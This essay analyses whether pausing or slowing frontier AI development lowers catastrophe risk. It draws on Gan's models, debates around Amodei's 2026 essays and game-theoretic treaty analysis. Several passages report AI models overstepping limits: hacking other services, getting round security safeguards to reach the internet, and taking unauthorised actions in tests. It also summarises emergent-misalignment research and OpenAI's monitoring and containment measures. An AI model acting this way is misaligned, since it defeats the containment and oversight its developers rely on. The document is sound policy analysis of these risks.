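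In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, the danger of being in a risky situation, from step risk, the danger of moving to a new one. A model already in use poses a state risk because it could act against its developers' intentions on any day, so the total danger grows with every month of use. Training a stronger model poses a step risk because it creates a system whose properties nobody knows yet. This danger comes from the advance itself, regardless of how long the developer took to make it.

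A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because people go on using the existing models. A slower pace spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. So if nobody learns anything useful in the extra time, slowing down can increase the total hazard.

Suppose, with invented figures, that today's models carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month and that moving to the next generation carries a 10% chance. A year's pause adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk and does not by itself reduce the 10%. If research during that year makes the next generation a third less dangerous, the 10% falls by about 3.3 points and the pause is clearly worthwhile. A reduction of only a twentieth would remove 0.5 points, which is less than the pause adds.

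### Gan's model

The economist Gan (2026) modeled this trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

A developer in the model divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to making its AI models more capable and 5% to making them safer. Its computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the developer covers the upper half of the capability range, which carries three quarters of the danger, in the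 last three months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects every later model. The chance of catastrophe per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

so each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from then on. These monthly hazards add up over time. A total of *H* means that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of 1.386 corresponds to 75%.

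Let *A* be the hazard still ahead, *w* the monthly hazard of the models already in use, and *m* the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes. A short pause lowers the total if

*mA* > *w*.

This resembles Bostrom's waiting rule, with danger from existing AI in place of deaths from disease. At the start of Gan's scenario, a one-month pause with the usual safety effort prevents about 0.119 of hazard and adds only 0.002. Later pauses add more hazard because the models in use are more dangerous, and they prevent less because less remains. From about month 16 of the 18-month scenario, such a pause does more harm than good.

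### The ceiling and the deadline

Gan then asked whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe that developers may create in a given period. He set it at about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Twelve months is roughly how long a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leaders stopped. Since development takes 18 months at full speed, the developer has 30 months in all.

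Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard rate can exceed 1, and at this rate people would have about a 6% chance of getting through a month. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Because returns to computing power diminish, putting all of it into safety, 20 times the usual share, speeds up learning only about 2.7 times. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

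The 17.2 months of safety research fits within 30 months, but the calculation leaves no computing power for building the more capable model. The result also depends on how productive the research is. At 57% of the productivity the scenario assumes, the research would take 30 months, and below that level no plan can keep both promises.

Gan proposed a plan that comes fairly close to this limit. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety and builds no stronger AI. Then it follows the full-speed development path one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs 12.5% of it rather than 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, he could neither find a plan that works nor show that none exists.

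These are the results for three versions of the plan, with productivity measured against the level the scenario assumes:

| Plan | Productivity | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Keeps the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of safety work, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | all | 13% | yes |
| The same | 100% | 2% | all | 13% | yes |
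| One year of safety work, then the usual 5% to safety | 100% | 9% | about half | 4.7% | no |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% to safety | 100% | 8% | about half | 4.1% | yes |

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The first plan reduces it to 8% even if research is fairly unproductive, but customers get nothing for two and a half years. The five-year loss looks small because services are worth far more after the final model arrives. A company with investors and competitors might find the two-year loss harder to accept, though Gan's developer obeys the rule.

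In the last plan, if a regulator can rule out research productivity below the assumed level, it can ask for 7.5 months of safety work instead of a year, and customers keep about half their services over the first two years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the services customers lose in a slowdown and make the slowdown more likely to work.

The monthly ceiling alone does not guarantee much safety, since a hazard just under it for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plans have a much lower total risk because their hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

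### Where the numbers come from

The inputs are unmeasured judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group judged that an 18-month race through this period would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and calculated that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to produce the 40% figure.

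So the model can't be evidence that safety research works this well, because the productivity it assumes restates the project's opinion. It is useful for working out what follows from that opinion and how much changes if the opinion is wrong. A developer that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would finish a year late at the assumed productivity, 25 months late at half that productivity, and 52 months late at a quarter.

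Many people think the starting risk is much lower than 75%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. When he repeated the analysis with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the productivity thresholds stayed the same, but only because he lowered the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling but thought the starting risk was lower would need less safety research to meet it.

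The first plan also works only if knowledge gained early stays useful. If half of that knowledge lost its value as models grew more capable, a year of safety work at the start would no longer be enough to keep both promises at the assumed productivity. That could easily happen if AIs that do AI research invent systems quite unlike today's, because methods developed for one kind of system might be of little use for another.

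The model gives its most surprising results when safety research achieves nothing. A rule that cuts the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 7.7% lengthens development to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. But a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points. The pause adds little risk because the first model is not very dangerous, and computing power grows in the meantime, so the developer gets through the most dangerous stages faster when development resumes.

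This reverses the usual worry about an overhang, because here the sudden jump after the pause reduces the risk. The result depends on assuming that an advance is equally dangerous whether developers make it quickly or slowly. Gan acknowledges that the pause could increase the risk if a rapid advance leaves less time to notice that something is wrong. I would not use this result to argue for a pause, and the first result is the better guide to the effect of wasted time.

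### Whether safety research needs stronger models

When to pause depends partly on whether researchers can learn what they need from the models they already have. Goertzel wanted to learn about AI ethics by building early systems, and Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to begin only once AGI exists. If they are right, an early pause wastes time that would be more useful later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so trying to solve their alignment problems seemed to him like studying human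 psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

The argument is convenient for Amodei, whose company spent those years building stronger models, because it implies that those models had to exist before anyone could make them safe. It is also plausible, since no 2023 model could have done what the OpenAI agents did in 2026, so nobody could have studied that behaviour in a real system. But Amodei did not say how much more productive safety research has become, and even a large improvement since 2023 might not be enough.

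Without some limit, the argument could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since the models of 2028 will presumably teach researchers more than those of 2026. Amodei's reason for acting now is that the danger is growing too. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet. The best time to pause depends on which grows faster as models get stronger, the danger they pose or what researchers can learn from them.

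Emergent misalignment is a useful test case. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on thousands of examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice or argued that AIs should enslave people, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, this broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model seemed to have learned something more general than how to write bad code.

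A few months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in much smaller models, using other kinds of narrow training, such as training on bad medical advice. One model had only half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Researchers without access to a leading company's systems could then repeat the experiment cheaply and look inside the models to see what had changed.

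The case partly supports each side. Researchers made the discovery in a leading model, and they didn't know what to look for in small models until then. But studying the effect did not require a leading model, and nothing about the small-model experiments suggests that they had to wait for GPT-4o. Better training had also made small models in 2025 much better than models of the same size a few years earlier, so the case doesn't show that researchers could have done this work in 2015.

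If other problems follow the same pattern, each new generation of models reveals things that people can study for a long time without building the next. A pause after such a discovery could be productive, even if researchers would eventually run out of new problems to find under a permanent halt. But one case can't establish the pattern, and this one may be unusually easy to reproduce because it shows up in short answers to simple questions. A half-billion-parameter model couldn't reproduce agents cooperating over many hours to escape their controls, because it lacks the necessary abilities.

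Gan estimated how the timing of a 12-month pause affects the chance of catastrophe, assuming that the computing power for capability research goes to safety during the pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and all its knowledge stays useful, pausing at the start is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, pausing at the start is still best because, by the time research improves, much of the danger it could have prevented has passed.

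Delaying the pause noticeably reduces the risk only if research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge loses its value along the way. The best time to start the pause is then a little after nine months, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe rather than 30%. This is a small gain for accepting nine months of extra danger first, and a regulator unsure about either condition might reasonably prefer to pause early.

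Bostrom reached nearly the opposite advice, to hurry to AGI and pause there, partly because he assumed a much larger jump in productivity when AGI arrives. That jump is more than twentyfold by Gan's measure, though it lasts only about four months. Their positions are also closer than they look, because Gan starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering, so even his earliest pause comes after much of the progress that Bostrom wants to hurry through.

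Anthropic raised a related objection to pausing alone in February 2026, arguing, according to Futurism, that its safety research would go out of date if it stopped while others built more powerful models. This would be a problem for a lone pause, but it also counts against relying on research done without one. If findings about one generation of models stop applying to the next, a developer that moves quickly has to relearn much of the same lesson each time, with less time to do it.

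### A year or two, or many years

People who favour slowing down disagree about how much time would be enough. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wanted developers to slow down enough to get through a treacherous period safely.

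Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research.

Gan's scenario shows how far apart these views are. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5% by pausing at the start, then following the same full-speed path, would require a pause of nearly four years if safety research got the usual 5% of computing power, but only 15 months if it got all of it. If research were half as productive, the 15 months would become about 32, and the usual share of computing power would never bring the risk down to 5%, because the danger from existing models would add up faster than research could reduce it.

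"A year or two" could be enough if developers put nearly everything into safety and the research is as productive as the scenario assumes. Either condition might not hold, and 5% is far from very small. Lifland's view looks more reasonable for anyone who wants high confidence, but it is also a judgment about research that nobody has done yet.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He conceded that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. It is unclear whether similar care would work on a superintelligence. Better security can contain a misbehaving model for as long as people are better at securing systems than the model is at breaking out. Building a model that wouldn't try to escape even if it could is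 a different research problem, and progress on security need not help solve it.

### What the companies did with their pauses in 2026

Several companies have now slowed down for safety, so we can examine how they used the time. OpenAI was the first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, the stage at which models learn to act as agents. OpenAI cited the July incident, in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reported, four other services. It also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

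OpenAI used the time mainly for security. Engineers put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models, cut more of these programs off from the internet, and removed shared services attackers might exploit. The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

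The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a real example of the trade-off in Gan's model. OpenAI let work resume piece by piece as it met the new security requirements, prioritizing safety and alignment research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model was behaving as intended.

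A second pause followed within weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September while it worked on safety. It later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

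Anthropic had also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) and gave pretraining researchers security tasks. It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

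On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, this time without an incident to prompt it. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes him explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

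*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 Anthropic technical staff moved to safety projects from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. Yicai added that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it would delay training again if the model did not meet its safety standards by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones.

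A LessWrong reader wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public false claim. Moving 100 researchers just to fake a delay would also be expensive. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much the next model will be delayed.

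These efforts are considerable, but it is hard to estimate how much they change the chance of catastrophe. The number of staff moved measures a company's effort rather than its results. The value of fixing 18,000 security problems depends on how serious they were and how many remain, since an intruder or an escaping model may need only one. Most of the reported work also concerns containment and theft, which matters a great deal for the kind of incident that happened in 2026, but much less for whether a future superintelligence would have aims that people can live with.

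OpenAI's two pauses show how hard it is to measure the safety gained from extra time. In August, it added controls so that no single security failure would give a model unauthorised access to the internet, but in September a model got such access anyway. The new controls may not yet have been in place everywhere, or the incident might have been much worse without them. We can't tell how much the August pause helped because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had skipped it.

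If Anthropic's six-week delay fell at the start of Gan's scenario, and safety research was as productive as he assumed, the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 71% with the usual safety effort, or to about 63% with all computing power devoted to safety. Both reductions are worth having if the danger is anywhere near that large, but they would not make the next model safe.

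Better evidence would have to link a particular piece of safety work to a change in how models behave. Developers could, for example, train two similar models, apply a new method to only one, and compare how often each breaks its instructions in situations it cannot distinguish from real use. They would then have to check whether the benefit survives in a stronger model, since a method that works only on the current generation adds little knowledge. A pause gives developers time to run such experiments, and the results would help decide how long the next pause should be.

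## What happens if others do not slow down

A developer can use a pause well and still leave the world less safe if someone less careful uses the same months to get ahead. People who make this objection often conflate two claims. One is that slowing AI development would be undesirable even if everybody did it, for example because people would die waiting for cures. The other is that nobody can get everybody to slow down.

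*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats whether restraint is feasible and whether it is desirable as separate questions. Its author is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both.

A goal that is probably out of reach can still be worth pursuing, unless a failed attempt would leave things worse than no attempt. Yudkowsky supposed in 2001, for example, that a failed ban would triple the danger. The harm depends on what is tried. A government that proposes a treaty and is refused loses little. A country that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival, and a treaty that one side secretly breaks could be worse still, because the other side has stopped preparing for that possibility.

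### The calls of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed it, but President Donald Trump did not. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", that the United States was leading China, and that he wanted to keep it that way.

The Chinese reaction was also hostile. The essay had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).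 Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it fearmongering. These responses came days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, with AI governance expected on the agenda (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

This is weak evidence that China would refuse to slow down on equal terms, because nobody had offered it equal terms, and Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace with measures that would put China at a disadvantage. It is better evidence that the two parts of the proposal conflict. Chip controls give a leader more room to slow down alone, but they also make the rival suspect that slowing is a trick.

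Some people building Chinese AI don't seem to want a race either. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year and is sad about it. But he thinks that if he delayed his company's training, other companies would end his career in the same way, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone.

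Liu and Trump give much the same reason for continuing, that the other side will. If that is their real reason, a credible promise from the other side to slow down could change their minds, but it would not if they want to win for its own sake.

### Less careful developers in the lead

How long a leader in AI can safely pause depends on how fast others catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

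It might buy more. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, added a second country to his model of the final 18 months of development. This follower starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If *G* is the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *d* the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, the follower needs

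ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

months to catch up. When copying at first contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. When copying contributes nothing, it lasts six.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards from it to find that copying would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured.

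He then calculated the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if the follower races while the leader takes various steps on its own. The results depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes, so the table gives two versions.

| What the leader does | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Catastrophe, if both carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
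| Pauses for 12 months and moves capability research into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and spends everything on customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Stays under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling worked well in Gan's model of a single developer, but here it is worse than racing. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up with an equally dangerous model and less safety research behind it. An early pause avoids this. The objection that others won't stop is therefore stronger against a risk ceiling than against an early pause.

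In these figures, whether a joint pause is worth proposing can also depend on how likely the rival is to agree. In the first version, a 24-month pause by both countries would cut the risk from 80% to 6.7%. If a government proposes this and the rival refuses, pausing alone for a year would still cut the risk to 29%, so the proposal is worth making however small its chance of success. If the government falls back on the risk ceiling instead, a refusal would raise the risk to 97%, and the proposal would need about a 19% chance of success to be worthwhile.

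The first version, however, optimistically assumes that the winner can make the loser's AI harmless, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If it can't, a one-year pause by the leader alone achieves little, because the follower still builds its own dangerous model later. In that case, sharing safety research with the follower helps most. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress in addition to its own, the risk after a lone pause would be 47% instead of 94%. A leader worried about careless rivals therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety work.

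A leader could also try to make its lead last longer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate of copying extends it to 14.9. This comparison leaves out the cost and difficulty of each measure, but it suggests that better protection against theft may be more valuable than chip controls. It would also probably cause less friction with the Chinese government.

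### Secrecy

Restrictions might also push AI development into projects that outsiders can't inspect. Such a project would be difficult to hide at present, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, and many of them would have to disappear from public view. In 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that any large secret state facility existed, but they expected that to change as governments realised what superintelligence could mean for them. This is a reason to introduce any restrictions early.

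Racing also produces secrecy. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), points out that competitors hide their research so that nobody can copy it, which makes public scrutiny harder. The choice is therefore between a few hidden, illegal projects and a larger number of legal but secretive ones. An illegal project would probably be slower than a legal one but would have fewer people checking it, and it is hard to know which effect would matter more.

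### Overhang

Chips can keep accumulating during a pause. In Gan's scenario, developers would have 16 times as much computing power after two years, which would make research four times as fast. Development that would have taken 18 months would then take six and a half, leaving less time to notice trouble.

Governments could in theory avoid the jump at the end of a pause by limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, or by raising the limit on training in small steps. Both approaches require governments to keep to the agreement as the pause ends, when the temptation to rush is greatest.

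Scher and colleagues considered the harsher remedy of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that supply them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to let the chips keep running so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted that a violator could move faster as a result.

### Entrenchment of large firms

Allyn reported the worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*,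 2026).

Suspicion is reasonable when four rivals all want to produce less of something. But the objection that a slowdown would stop competitors from catching up is compatible with the fear that they would overtake a leader that slows down only if the two claims concern different competitors. For example, a slowdown could let a Chinese company that ignores it catch up while holding back an American start-up that has to obey it.

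How a slowdown affects small firms depends on its rules. Everyone else gains on the leaders if only the leaders slow down, but if every developer has to pay for the same inspections, the cost falls hardest on the smallest. A strict limit on training could be worst for newcomers, because a company that already owns a powerful model could keep selling it while nobody else was allowed to train one. Governments could reduce that advantage by requiring such companies to license their models on fair terms.

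The lawsuit mainly threatens coordination between companies. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with competitors, and companies that obey the same law are not colluding. The legal risk is a reason for governments to set the pace, though it may also discourage companies from discussing safety in the meantime. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such discussions.

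### The case for racing

Some people go further and argue that a country should race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this argument in detail before responding to it. It holds that AGI may arrive soon, and that whoever controls it first could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate every rival. A country's security would then depend on who controls AGI first, and the argument assumes that other countries are racing or soon will be. Proponents can add that a small lead could quickly become decisive if AI speeds up its own development, that delay leads to deaths, and that safety research needs stronger models.

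On this view, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They lower the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1, because racing makes several catastrophes more likely at once. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. Much safety research consists of tests that reveal when a model is too dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. Other dangers would remain even if alignment were solved. A country about to lose might start a war to prevent it, and AI that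 could locate nuclear submarines would weaken the deterrence that depends on their staying hidden. Reducing these dangers takes legislation and diplomacy, among other things, and faster AI does not speed those up much.

They also lower the value of winning from 4 to 3. A rival slightly behind may still be too strong to dominate. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model. In 2025, AI companies could not reliably prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models. A leader that rushes may also lose control of its own AI, in which case no country wins.

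They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but under their payoffs it is still never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, both choices now have a payoff of 3. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and holding back has a payoff of 0.

This reverses only if mutual restraint is worth more than winning, and the paper does predict that cooperation would bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country should hold back whenever its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The paper cautions against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the order is enough to show that people who disagree about racing need to settle how a victory over a rival compares with a deal with that rival, and how likely the rival is to keep the deal.

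A country can partly influence how likely its rivals are to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too, so believing in a race can help cause one. They don't say what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is. In 2025 they could point out that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies released their models openly. Trump's answer to Amodei suggests that the first part of a race, believing in it, has come much closer since then.

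Deterrence is another way to stop a rival. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert means or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and so would not attempt such a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the regime might buy some time but are unsure that it is wise. If data centres became hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data centre could start a nuclear war. Deterrence also works only if states understand the threat. Bombing would not stop algorithms from improving, and better algorithms would eventually let developers work without huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that countries can verify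 and enforce.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

If two countries agree to pause, the gap in AI capability between them stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work in the second year, it would have far more computing power than if it had cheated in the first month, and would catch up sooner. In Gan's baseline, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years.

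This matters because the other country has to discover the cheating and respond before it is too late. To see when cheating pays, Gan gave each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers in time. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would uncover cheating per month, and *w* the number of months they have. The chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and cheating does not pay if

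(1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

As *w* shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

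| Month of the pause | Months a violator needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Still worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when a violator needs 6.9 months. So the countries would want to end the pause about five months short of the 24 months needed to cut the risk from 80% to 6.7%. A 12-month pause is easier to sustain but leaves a 27% risk.

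Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Agreements are also harder to maintain between countries closer in strength. At the outset, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the baseline agreement to work.

In the baseline, the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. Gan considered an agreement that requires both countries to do the same safety research, with verification. Over a 36-month pause, this would lower the risk from 2.3% to 1.6%. A violator could still catch up just as quickly, but both sides would value the pause more, so they would be less tempted to cheat and would do more to prevent cheating. When Gan applied the same proportional reduction to the risk in his payoffs, the agreement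 lasted until month 25.5, just long enough for the two-year pause.

These dates depend on assumptions at every step. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, as are the length and danger of development in Gan's earlier model. Gan himself chose the figures for the growth of computing power, the follower's slower safety progress, the value of each outcome and the price of monitoring. He also treated a temporary lead as decisive in itself. In his baseline, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting.

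The payoffs also assume that governments put the risk from a race at 40%, half the model's estimate. When Gan used the model's estimates instead, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and the rival would know this. Finally, the 6.7% figure assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the country behind carries on to the end, the same pause leaves a 79% risk.

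I trust the direction more than the dates. A pause that lets hardware accumulate becomes harder to police over time, so negotiators should expect to need more inspection in its third year than in its first. This complicates the AI Futures Project's own proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty for a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in 2010, when it was called the Singularity Institute, doubted that such a treaty could be enforced. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They think the two could get most other countries to join, and that a deal between the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

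The draft would make it illegal to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² it would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. According to the draft, nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and the limit is low because setting it too high could be fatal.

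To enforce this, the coalition would track down existing chips and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and inspectors would have physical access to declared chips. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, had no such inspections. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if nothing else worked, direct disruption of their projects.

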